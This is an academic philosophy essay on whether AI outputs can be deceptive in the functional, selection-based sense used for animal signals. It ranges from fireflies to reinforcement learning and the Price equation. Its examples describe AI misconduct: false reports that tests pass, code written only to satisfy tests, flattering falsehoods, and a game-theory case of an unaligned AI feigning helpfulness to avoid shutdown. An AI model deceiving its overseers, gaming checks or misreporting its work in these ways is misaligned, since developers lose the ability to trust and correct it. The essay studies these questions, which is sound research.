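Other theorists of animal deception do without intention in different ways. Brian Skyrms uses probabilities. The information that a message *m* carries about a situation *q* is

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ ( P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*) ),

which is positive if the message makes the situation more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. A message carries misinformation if it raises the probability of something untrue or lowers the probability of the truth. Skyrms calls it deceptive if it also benefits the sender systematically at the receiver's expense.

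Suppose that before a male firefly sees a reply, he has a 1% chance of finding a female of his kind on the ground below, a 1% chance of finding a *Photuris* and a 98% chance of finding neither. A reply changes these chances to 60%, 40% and zero. If a *Photuris* sent it, her flash has made the false possibility of a female of his kind 60 times as probable, which is about 5.9 bits of misinformation. She benefits and he dies, so Skyrms counts this as deception.

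Fallis and Peter Lewis also require a benefit to the sender, but they add that the message must make the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. In the example, the probability of the true situation has also risen, from 1% to 40%. One standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth, so a lower score is better. The male's score falls from 1.94 to 0.72. He is better informed than before, so on this account the firefly has not deceived him. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, considers this a significant problem for the account, because biologists treat the firefly as a core example of deception.

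Birch also thinks that Artiga and Paternotte's account includes too much. It leaves open what counts as misinformation, so it could be combined with Skyrms's measure. Suppose a status light turns red whether one test has failed or all of them have. When only one has failed, the red light raises the probability of the false claim that all have failed, which counts as misinformation on Skyrms's measure. If the designers chose the light for the state it produces in whoever sees it, both of Artiga and Paternotte's conditions hold. But the light is only vague, and it is as precise as two colours allow. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that Skyrms's account classifies some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive.

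Birch proposes that deception is the strategic exploitation of a receiver. The signal must cause a response that the receiver makes because it is useful in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable. Selection must also have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of what follows from that response in the actual situation. A male firefly comes down because doing so is useful when there is a mate below, so *Photuris* is exploiting him. An engineer who checks the tests whenever the light is red does something useful whether one test has failed or all of them, so the light does not exploit the engineer.

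Like Artiga and Paternotte, Birch doesn't require deception to harm the victim. His example is the southern pied babbler. Adults make a purring call when they bring food, and nestlings learn the connection by the age of 14 days. Soon after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm, when they have no food, and the young move towards them and away from the predator. Birch's account counts this as deception, but Skyrms's full definition doesn't, because the young benefit.

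Artiga and Paternotte reply to Birch, Fallis and Lewis in *Deception as Mimicry*, which treats deception as a kind of mimicry. That view would presumably exclude the status light, which doesn't imitate anything.

Krstić uses these rival theories to answer a possible charge of circularity, that he supports the functional analysis with cases like belladonna and then uses that analysis to show that the cases are deception. He replies that Skyrms's kind of theory and Birch's lead to the same verdicts on his human cases, so the verdicts do not depend on his own theory.

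This reply is weaker than it looks because biologists and philosophers built those theories to do without intention, so someone who thinks that human deception requires intention has no reason to treat them as neutral. Birch says that biological deception is a technical term and that matching our ordinary intuitions matters little in defining it. Self-deception gives Krstić better support. If deceiving requires an intention, a person who deceives himself must be aware of his plan to carry it out and unaware of it to fall for it. A functional analysis avoids this paradox without treating self-deception as a mere mistake.

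### The argument applied to AI

If a function to mislead is enough for deception, an argument about AI systems needs no premise about what they want or know:

1. Reinforcement learning makes some kinds of output more common because earlier outputs of those kinds scored well.
2. Some of these kinds scored well because they misled whoever gave the score.
3. So outputs of those kinds have the function to mislead.
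4. So they deceive when they succeed in misleading someone.

The first premise is hard to deny as a description of training. But a function requires selection, and philosophers dispute whether changing one network's weights selects anything. Krstić's version of the argument is especially vulnerable to this objection because he takes his theory of functions from Justin Garson. Garson allows things to acquire functions by persisting better than their neighbours, as synapses do, but he requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. It isn't obvious what that population would be in a network.

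The second premise is a claim about causes, so showing that a high-scoring output was false does not establish it. The false belief may have been a by-product of whatever earned the score. The premise also needs an evaluator that can be misled. A human rater plainly can be misled, but the case is less clear when the evaluator is a program that runs tests. Code written only to pass the tests makes the program record a success that isn't there. Whether that counts as misleading depends on how thin a notion of misinformation one accepts, which Artiga and Paternotte leave open.

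Even if both premises are true, they don't establish that an output has the function to mislead the user reading it, because the people such outputs misled in training were raters. In Krstić's example, a snake's playing dead has the function to mislead even when the onlooker is not a predator. A report that spread because it misled raters could likewise have the function to mislead a developer. But Krstić ties functions to contexts, and the function of playing dead does not carry over to acting in a play. There are separate disputes about how far a user's situation can differ from a rater's before the function is lost, and about whether the function belongs to the system or only to the people who set up the training.

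The step also implies that whether a report is deceptive can depend on when in training it occurs. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes some members of a population misuse a signal. They call this a collective error and not deception, because the misuse has not yet spread by misleading anyone. By the same reasoning, the first false report of success that a model produces in training is not deceptive, even if the rater believes it. Once training has made such reports common because raters believed them, a word-for-word identical report is deceptive, so inspecting the two reports could not show which one is deceptive.

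The last step depends entirely on the functional definition, and anyone who requires an intention will reject it. Suppose a training program weights Shkolnikov's coins, adjusting them after each run according to a user's rating. Users who don't know about a trade give higher ratings, so the mechanism comes to hide its trades nearly every time. It is still only two coins, but on the functional view it now deceives its users. Shkolnikov would deny that it is deceitful, and Krstić could agree that it isn't, since it intends nothing.

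Passion flowers carry structures that look like butterfly eggs close to hatching. *Heliconius* butterflies avoid them, so their larvae don't eat the plant. Artiga and Paternotte count the flower as deceptive. Readers who agree have little reason to find it absurd that a pair of coins deceives someone, since the flower doesn't think either.

Calling an output deceptive in this sense leaves open whether anyone is to blame. Krstić thinks people can be to blame for misleading others unintentionally, but he regards the Venetian women as blameless because nobody could have expected them to realise what they were doing. He doesn't offer a general account of when such deceivers are at fault.

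### Definitions that do not mention selection

Applying the argument to a real system requires knowing why certain outputs scored well, and outsiders seldom have the records that would show this. Most definitions of deception that AI researchers use seem to avoid this problem, though some raise it in another form.

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. They represent a situation as a causal game, a diagram of what each player can observe and choose and how those choices affect payoffs. In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human interests or not, and only the AI can observe which. It chooses whether to help, and then a human decides whether to shut it down. Helping gains an aligned AI one point and loses an unaligned AI one point, but either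 kind gains ten points if it stays on and loses ten if the human shuts it down. So both kinds help, and the human, who cannot tell them apart, leaves them on.

The AI has an incentive to deceive because three conditions hold. If it had simply acted according to its type, the human would have shut it down half the time. If the human could observe its type directly, the AI's behaviour would not affect the human's decision, and that decision would have been different.

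This definition applies to games with specified payoffs. Nobody has specified payoffs for a chatbot's conversations, and a researcher who fills them in from what training rewarded is using training history. An incentive to deceive also differs from a function to deceive. In another example from Ward and colleagues, an AI has an incentive to deceive as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, which a selected-effects theorist might call a by-product rather than a function.

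In later work, Ward and others draw on Carson and Mahon, two defenders of the traditional view. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), researchers can test the resulting definition on behaviour alone, because accepting a claim means acting as though it is true. An assistant that reports that all the tests pass and then starts repairing the code that failed them is not acting as though its report is true. An observer can see this mismatch without training records, and it distinguishes the assistant from one that has misread the results.

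Peter Park and colleagues define AI deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth", as Shkolnikov reports. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, so it covers behavior ranging from bluffing at poker to flattering users. Anyone can observe whether a system regularly causes false beliefs. But if the system has no goals, "in pursuit of" needs explaining, and a history of selection is one of the few explanations available. Without an explanation, the phrase may only mean that the falsehoods tend to be useful.

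*AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), takes what it calls a functional lens, but "functional" here refers to a signal's present effects, not its selection history. On this definition, a signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the sender's, acts rationally on it, and thereby benefits or could benefit the sender. The definition avoids intentions but still requires the AI system to have beliefs.

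The definition also fails the Error Condition. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model that strongly favours a true answer will occasionally produce a false one. If the user believes the false answer and rates it highly, all three parts of the definition could hold even though the falsehood was an accident. Chen and colleagues deal with such cases separately, when they distinguish deception from hallucination. They look for falsehoods that become more likely the more they benefit the system, that recur and strengthen in similar contexts, and that demonstrably affect what the receiver does. They take recurrence to indicate a learned pattern, so they use learning as evidence of deception although their definition leaves it out.

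These signs are useful to someone without training records because experiments on the finished system can reveal at least some of them. Shkolnikov suggests testing whether a model favours a falsehood about a simulated insider trade only when the falsehood benefits it. Denying a trade it made protects the model's gains, but falsely confessing to a trade it did not make gains it nothing. If the model favours the falsehood only in the first case, that is evidence that the advantage of misleading contributes to its preference. Shkolnikov warns that the strategy may still have come from the training data or the prompt and not from the model itself. An origin in training is no objection to the functional view, which holds that the function comes from training.

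Some definitions drop the Error Condition altogether. Christian Tarsney counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people further from what they would believe if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. This definition is easy to apply without training records. But it makes the person who is wrong about Sydney a deceiver, and it counts every honest chatbot error that users tend to believe as deception.

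In his 2026 conference paper *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger argues that behavioural definitions like Tarsney's include forms of deception too simple to pose a large-scale threat, and give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. He instead defines *strategic* deception using states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do. The system must have a belief-like state that some claim is false, a desire-like state that the other party accept it, and a belief-like state that its behaviour will bring this about. These states must cause the behaviour, and the other party must end up accepting the claim. Berger requires so little for a system to have such states that he thinks even a thermostat has very limited ones.

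Applying this definition requires experiments on the current model but no knowledge of its training history, so the definition and the functional view can classify the same model differently. A model whose training made flattering falsehoods common might have no desire-like state about what users believe, and it would then be deceptive in Krstić's sense without deceiving strategically. A model that follows a user's instructions to run a scam might meet all of Berger's conditions even if training never rewarded it for misleading anyone.

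## The case that AI outputs have only borrowed purposes

A tenant can learn from a photocopy of her lease whether she may sublet, but only because somebody wrote the lease. Sceptics about AI functions think a chatbot's answer about the lease is more like the photocopy than a honeybee's dance. On their view, any meaning or purpose the answer has comes from the people who wrote the training text, rated earlier answers or built the product. The sceptics disagree about what the system itself lacks.

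### Success at predicting words

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argued that a language model can't represent dogs or rivers because it performs only linguistic tasks. Predicting the next word is such a task because a model can do it equally well with false sentences as with true ones. Butlin thought chatbots were more promising because some of their tasks concern things other than words. A chatbot that books train tickets, for instance, succeeds only if the passenger ends up with a valid ticket. He also thought a chatbot could have our concepts without eyes or ears, because people share concepts through language. In Hilary Putnam's example, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm" because others in her community can tell them apart.

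One reply is that a linguistic task may require non-linguistic knowledge. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats the restriction to text as the main obstacle, but argues that text-only models may still represent things in the world. Suppose the distances between a model's vectors for French towns match the distances between the towns. The match alone proves little, since one can find some match between almost any two things. But if the model uses these distances to work out which of two towns is nearer to Paris, the match helps explain why it answers correctly, which gives us more reason to think the vectors are about the towns.

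A sceptic can still ask why training kept those vectors. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models struggle to meet the teleosemantic requirement for a suitable selection history. It concludes that the internal features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words tend to appear together. Pre-training strengthened the town vectors because they helped to predict what people write about towns. If most writers had put Lyon north of Paris, training would have favoured vectors that did the same.

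The paper claims that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, which reach the model through text and through raters' judgements. The myth that you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon shows why this is hard to avoid. If most raters believe it, an answer that repeats it will tend to score higher than one that corrects it. Flies and small, dark, moving things coincide in the frog's pond, but raters' beliefs differ from the facts whenever the raters are wrong, and the score then follows the belief. By the test that worked for Sober's toy, training selected for agreement with raters.

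But the facts also explain much of what raters believe. If raters check each answer against the tenant's lease, an answer can match their beliefs only by matching the lease. Accuracy is then a link in the causal chain that leads to the score, as oxygen uptake was for Neander's antelopes, though careless raters break this link. So how well the paper's conclusion fits a subject depends on how well the raters checked the answers. It fits least well where a program gives the score, for example by running code, because the program has no beliefs for the model to match.

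It is also unclear whose beliefs count as "human beliefs". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes several ways to understand what raters do. On its extension model, raters judge as the system's designers would if they had the time, so the designers can overrule any rating they think is mistaken. On its evidence model, ratings can be evidence of what a wider community believes, so designers may have reason to respect ratings they disagree with. These models concern how designers ought to treat ratings, but the training program responds only to the choices it receives. If a rater follows the company's guidelines and chooses an answer she privately thinks is false, training still favours that answer, even though it has not changed her beliefs.

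Models can be competent even if all this is true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have world-relevant abilities, including understanding, without states that are directed at the world. However, *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that if truths about the world reach a model only through the people who supply its text and feedback, those people can easily distort them.

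### The raters' contact with the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training is genuine selection and that raters' judgements bring facts about the world into it, but denies that this gives the model its own connection to the world. A frog that strikes at the wrong things goes hungry, so the animal whose eyes track flies is also the animal that needs them. With a language model, the raters are the ones who have dealt with fires and landlords, and the model learns to produce text that satisfies them.

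Cojocariu compares a photograph of a cat with an AI-generated picture of one. The photograph preserves the layout and colours of a real scene, though he thinks no one would say that it refers to the cat. The generated picture might look exactly the same, but the cat in it never existed. He thinks language models are like the generated picture, and also like a map that someone drew from other maps without visiting the terrain.

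The map comparison seems to help Cojocariu's opponents. A map of Paris copied from older maps is still a map of Paris, and if the copyist misplaces a street, the map is wrong about Paris. The generated picture doesn't fit the case well either, because he grants that people's encounters with fire are among the distant causes of a model's weights.

Cojocariu's most detailed example is a group of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their own language soon changes. "Outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum, and "heavy" shifts because gravity is only 38% as strong as on Earth. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself.

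A frog in a laboratory also goes on snapping at pellets, and its species would change only after many generations. Under theories based on functions, we should expect a state to outlast the conditions that gave it its function, and this explains how it can be in error. So the bad advice on Mars doesn't show that the model's states lack functions. But the example does show a real difference, because the frog's detector stops firing if you take away the fly, whereas nothing in a text-only model changes when a fire goes out.

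Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer with their uranium example, since people depend on indirect connections too. But a physicist who has never seen a quark has seen many other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model differs from people in this respect, and Cojocariu thinks the difference is decisive. On his account, a child learning the word "cat" already knows cats from seeing, hearing and touching them, and the word attaches to that experience. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference itself requires this kind of involvement, or whether the human way of referring to things is one of several.

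Cojocariu also claims that in biology, the organism whose states have content is always the one whose survival drives the selection. Honeybees are an awkward case for this claim, because the workers that dance seldom reproduce. Selection shaped their dances mainly by how the dances benefited the queen and her offspring. The dancer does fly over the same meadows as the rest of the colony, so she has the direct contact that Cojocariu wants. But her dance shows that a signal can owe its function to benefits that went to other organisms.

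*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) supports a weaker version of his complaint. It argues that teleosemantics explains what states represent within a system that already puts them to organised use, but not how a system comes to be organised that way. Anyone who applies the theory to a neural network therefore has to show that later parts of the network use the state in question. The Othello experiments showed this for one small network by altering its record of the board, which changed its predictions.

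Recent robots make the restriction to text less important. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the positions of the robot's own body and records of its movements. In these systems, training keeps some states because they help the robot choose actions that succeed. That would not satisfy Cojocariu, who says that adding a camera to a system that learns from huge batches of data at once gives it sensory data, but not the series of encounters an animal has, each of which matters to the animal. He really requires a creature with something at stake. The selected-effects definition of function does not require this, although most of its examples come from living things.

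### Sentences without a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's sentences have no literal meaning. Their first premise is that what a sentence means on a particular occasion depends partly on what the speaker intends. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her hearers can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though her hearers reasonably interpreted it differently.

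They give other cases where the words leave the meaning open. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if nobody intended one of these readings, there is no fact about which is correct. They extend the point to all language, because sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and a community could have adopted any of countless conventions for using them. A speaker's intention settles which convention she is following. For example, she may be using "boot" for footwear, as in Canada, or for the back of a car, as in Britain.

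The second premise is that language models lack the necessary intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* supports this partly by describing all of training as predicting tokens, the pieces of text that a model handles. On that description, any implicit intention a model had would be an intention to predict tokens. The description fits pre-training and fine-tuning on examples, but it fits reinforcement learning poorly, because there the training program scores finished replies, and the highest-scoring reply may not appear in any dataset.

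Some philosophers answer that a model could defer to the linguistic community, as Putnam's speaker does with "elm". Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that people sometimes do this. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats the sentence without knowing which kind of bat, the first speaker's intention fixes what her report means. But this sort of deference passes on somebody's intention, and it is hard to say whose intention a model would pass on when it writes a new sentence about a tenant's lease.

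Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text can inherit its meaning from the human text a model learned from. They find new names harder to account for. If a model names something that nobody has named before and keeps using the name, no earlier human use explains what the name refers to. One could explain such cases by supposing that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has these whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well, and on that view a language model might have them.

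In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn take a position between these camps. They argue that a system can assert things only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the people it deals with can sanction it. Sanctions matter because assertion is a social practice in which speakers answer for what they say. On this account, the outputs of pre-trained models lack a descriptive function. Fine-tuning for correctness may give them one, but people still could not sanction the model. Butlin and Viebahn also discuss proxy assertion, in which a person who can answer for a claim uses an AI system to assert it on their behalf.

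On this account, the coding assistant's report that all the tests pass may have the function of describing the tests without being an assertion by the assistant. If lying requires asserting, as most philosophers think, the assistant could not lie to the developer. But its report could still mislead the developer, and could have the function of misleading.

### Hammers, pointers and weeds

Many people would say that an AI system's functions, like a hammer's, are its makers' purposes. On the usual theory of artefacts, an object's function is the effect for which somebody made it or keeps it. Karen Neander, who defined the functions of organs through selection, accepted a theory like this for artefacts. It allows a new invention to have a function straight away, so the first parachute was for slowing a fall before anyone had jumped with it. Other philosophers, including Beth Preston, give more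 weight to an artefact's history. People go on making hammers because earlier hammers drove nails, whatever the first hammer-maker had in mind.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, applies a similar idea to language models. He argues that a model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed, and doesn't directly represent the world. People mostly use the model, he says, to generate fictitious members of that class. On this view, the assistant's report is something like an invented example of a good report. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) extends this kind of scepticism to AI systems with an internal model of the world. Every such model leaves things out, and the paper argues that only people determine which omissions are correct.

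In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models with PID controllers, devices that hold a machine's speed or temperature steady. Engineers adjust these controllers until they guide the machine successfully, and people judge the success of both controllers and language models. He asks why such adjustments should give a language model's states a special status.

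One possible answer is that a controller's states have functions of their own too, so having a maker would be no obstacle to having them. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, traces a chain in which gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent and evolution optimised people. Its author sees no need to include this chain in a theory of meaning. If every purpose belonged to whatever came earlier in the chain, our own purposes would belong to evolution.

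The theory of makers' purposes has more trouble with behaviour that no maker wanted. Animal breeding is a better comparison here than toolmaking. Pointers freeze and face game birds because hunters preferred dogs that did, so the behaviour has the same purpose whether we judge by the hunters' aims or by the history of selection. In rice fields, the two standards can give different answers. Farmers who weed by hand pull up the barnyard grass they recognise, so the seedlings that look most like rice tend to survive. Some varieties now look so much like young rice that farmers have trouble telling them apart, which biologists call Vavilovian mimicry, after the botanist Nikolai Vavilov. If the resemblance has a function, it is to keep farmers from recognising the weed, which no farmer wanted.

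False reports of success are more like the weed than the pointer. A company that wants accurate reports may still reward false ones, because its raters can't always tell the difference. On the maker's theory, these reports are malfunctions, which is a fair description of the product. But what the company wanted doesn't explain why they became common. Unlike ordinary malfunctions, they spread because they scored well.

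A defender of the theory might say that the company wanted whatever its raters preferred. In that case it wanted the false reports that raters preferred, and the theory leads to the same conclusion as the selected-effects account. If the company instead wanted only accurate reports, the theory can't explain why the false ones persist. The theory works better when somebody wants people to be misled. A fraudster who sets up a chatbot to extract bank details gives its messages a function to mislead, even if nothing in the model's training did.

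### Outputs aimed at what raters believe

If training aims outputs at raters' beliefs and not at the facts, some accusations of deception are harder to support. Berger's definition of strategic deception and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit both depend on what the system takes to be true. A model whose states represented only what people write or think about the tests might have no view of its own about whether the tests passed, and so nothing to conceal.

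Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition requires a misinformative state in the person misled, rather than meaning in the output itself, and sceptics accept that people have beliefs about the world. The firefly's flash can deceive a male even if the flash has no meaning of its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a chatbot's outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. People can presumably gain false beliefs in the same way. Borrowed meaning may even help an output to mislead, as when the developer believes the false report because it looks like one a person would write.

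In one respect, the sceptics strengthen the case for a function to mislead. That case requires raters' beliefs to explain why certain outputs became common. Cojocariu says that RLHF selects for text that satisfies evaluators, and an evaluator's satisfaction often depends on what the text leads her to believe. His view also makes it harder to call a false answer that a rater believed an honest error. Such an answer was a failure rewarded by mistake if training favoured accuracy, but a success if training favoured whatever satisfied raters.

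But an answer can satisfy raters without changing what they believe. Raters scored the answer about the Great Wall highly because they already accepted the myth. A user may later pick up the myth from the chatbot, but the answer gave no rater a new false belief, so misleading people does not explain its score. The rater of the false test report, by contrast, had no opinion about the tests before reading it, and the report got its score by producing a belief. A true report would have produced the same belief and received the same score, so the score alone does not show that training favoured the report for being misleading.

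## Does gradient descent count as selection?

The arguments so far that an output can have a function to mislead all assume that training selects something. Natural selection works on many organisms that differ from one another, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent changes the weights of a single network, without rivals or deaths. If this means gradient descent isn't selection, then training can't give a false report of success a function, no matter how many raters believed earlier reports like it.

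Theories of function differ over what a process must involve to create functions, so this objection may succeed under some theories but not others. It also matters which stage of training produced the behaviour.

### Copying, competition and feedback

Ruth Millikan sets the strictest condition. She holds that a thing has a function in its own right only if it belongs to a family whose members are copies of earlier ones. Roughly, one thing copies another if it shares some feature with the original and would have differed in that feature if the original had. Hearts meet this condition because genes carry the pattern from parent to offspring. Millikan thinks behaviors learned by trial and error meet it too. When a rat presses a lever and gets food, she treats its later presses as copies of the successful one.

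Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, doubts that this is copying. The rat may simply keep its disposition to press and lose other dispositions. He sees no reason why that should stop the pressing from having a function, so he drops the copying requirement. On his definition, a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some items last longer than others.

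His main example is the synapse, the junction through which a nerve cell acts on another cell. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one does. Synapses don't reproduce, but the remaining one is there because it drove out the others. Experiments on kittens point to similar competition. If one eye stays covered from birth, most cells in the visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if both eyes stay covered, so lack of use alone can't explain why cells stop responding to a covered eye.

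Without some limit, Garson's definition would give functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness is a function of the rocks. Garson answers that the rocks aren't a population, because each rock's chance of lasting is independent of the others. Karen Neander asked about a pile in which the hard rocks wear down the soft ones. Garson replies that members of a proper population affect most of the others. He measures this by dividing the number of pairs that affect each other by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks piled in a pyramid have 18 touching pairs out of 45, which gives 0.4. The synapses on a muscle fibre score close to 1, because the fibre has room for only one.

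Garson also holds that a connection doesn't gain a new function merely by getting stronger with use. Under Hebb's rule, when one nerve cell often activates another, the connection between them strengthens, and this can happen without any other connection losing out. A training method could likewise strengthen useful connections in an artificial network without any competition.

On Nicholas Shea's account, learning gives a system functions if feedback from earlier outcomes helps to explain why the system now works as it does, as with his basketball player. This requires neither copying nor a population.

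The comparison between learning and natural selection is much older than these theories. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) mentions Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect", an early account of how rewards shape behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner made the comparison explicit in his 1981 article "Selection by Consequences". He argued that an animal's behaviour, like a species' traits, becomes more or less common because of its past consequences, and he allowed that machines made by living things could work this way too. His idea suggests testing each stage of training by asking whether the model did something and whether the result made it do that kind of thing more often.

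### Who are the rivals?

The usual defense of the comparison with evolution is that gradient descent does choose between variants. At each step the weights could change in countless directions, and the program changes them in the one that reduces the error fastest. Like evolution, it responds only to local conditions, without foresight.

But the program finds that direction by calculus and never tries the others. The untried changes had no effects, so they can't have lost out because of their effects. Evolution also needs a separate source of variants, such as mutation, whereas a single gradient calculation supplies both the change and the reason for making it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe natural selection as a passive filter that blocks or permits what organisms have already produced. Gradient descent isn't a filter in this sense, because it makes the changes itself. Luque's computer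 game suggests that selection needn't filter anything out, but even that game contains both alternatives, the red balls and the blue balls.

Selection between whole networks does sometimes happen, as when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases only one. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes experiments in which each network in a population learned by gradient descent, and the networks that ended up performing better contributed more to the next generation. Such selection could give a function to whatever distinguished the successful networks, but it wouldn't explain a habit that every version picked up during its own training.

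A better defence starts from the different answers one network can give. A model can answer the same request confidently on one occasion and cautiously on the next. These ways of answering are real variants, and reinforcement learning gives them different scores.

### Reinforcement learning and the Price equation

Suppose that a model can give any of several answers to a request. Write π(*y*) for the probability that it gives answer *y*, and *R*(*y*) for the score, or reward, that *y* receives. The average reward is

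*J* = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*),

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. The training program needs to know how *J* would change if it changed the weights. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight. The reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change:

∇*J* = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇π(*y*) = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*).

The second step uses the fact that the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The result is an average over the answers that the model gives, so the program can estimate it by letting the model answer and scoring what comes out. The list ∇log π(*y*) is the direction in which to change the weights to make *y* more likely. Each answer therefore pulls the weights in its own direction, with a strength proportional to its reward. This is the policy-gradient rule. ("Policy" is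 the RL term for a system's way of choosing what to do.)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0. It follows that ∇log π(*y*) is zero on average. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and here the second part vanishes. So, for a small step size η,

expected change in the weights = η Cov(*R*, ∇log π).

A covariance doesn't change if we add a constant to one of the quantities, so giving every answer ten extra points would make no difference on average. If all answers earned the same reward, the expected change would be zero. An answer gains only by scoring better than the alternatives, which is what "differential" means in Garson's definition.

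Evolutionary biologists use a similar formula. In the 1970s, George Price showed how to split any change in a population's average into two parts, which Frank writes as

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is a trait, such as the weight of a mouse, and *z̄* is its average. Each type's relative fitness, *w*, is its share of the population after the change divided by its share before. The first term is the change caused by some types becoming more common, for example because heavier mice have more young. The second is an average (E) of the changes within each type, for example when young mice are heavier than their parents because food has improved.

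We can compare the two formulas by treating the possible answers as a population in which each answer leaves copies in proportion to its reward, which must therefore be positive. If an answer's "trait" is its direction, ∇log π(*y*), then the first term of the Price equation is Cov(*R*, ∇log π) divided by the average reward. So the policy gradient moves the weights in the same direction that this copying would shift the population's average trait.

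### Two styles of answer

The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares of different types in a population change over time. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives a version in which time moves in rounds. A type's share in the next round is its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's average fitness.

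Suppose a coding assistant reports on its work in two styles. Confident reports earn an average reward of 0.8 and cautious ones earn 0.4, for whatever reason. At first, 10 per cent of its reports are confident, so the average reward is 0.44. After one round, the confident share is 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.44, or about 18 per cent. The odds of a confident report double every round.

| Round | Confident reports | Average reward |
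|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.66 |

The cautious reports earn 0.4 throughout, and they become rarer only because the confident ones earn more.

The natural policy gradient produces these numbers exactly. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities of the answers change, whereas a plain gradient step measures it by how much the weights change. In the simplest set-up, it multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(η × reward) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows this for a more general case. With the rewards above and η at about 1.73, the odds double at every step. As the steps get smaller, the process approaches the continuous replicator equation, in which an answer's share *x* grows at the rate *x* ×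 (the answer's reward − the average reward).

The match doesn't require a population of learners. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the limit concerns the learning rate, not the population, so a single learner taking very small steps can behave like a population whose types reproduce at different rates. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved a result of this kind in 1997 for Cross learning, a rule in which a learner becomes more likely to repeat an action that has just earned it a reward.

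The ordinary policy gradient differs from the replicator equation in a way that affects what we can say about functions. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the policy gradient has an extra factor, the probability of the answer, so rare answers spread slowly. At the same learning rate, confident reports with a share of 10 per cent would grow at 18 per cent of the speed given by the replicator equation, and those with a share of 1 per cent at about 2 per cent of it.

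With three styles, the best one can even become less common for a while. Suppose 60 per cent of the reports are in a style that earns a reward of 0.6, 39 per cent are in one that earns 0.2, and 1 per cent are in one that earns 0.8. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the best style's share falls at first because the most common style gains so much faster. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that in an idealised model, every style with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. They also prove that if two styles tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead. Its lead then comes only from its head start, so the lead is not evidence of a function.

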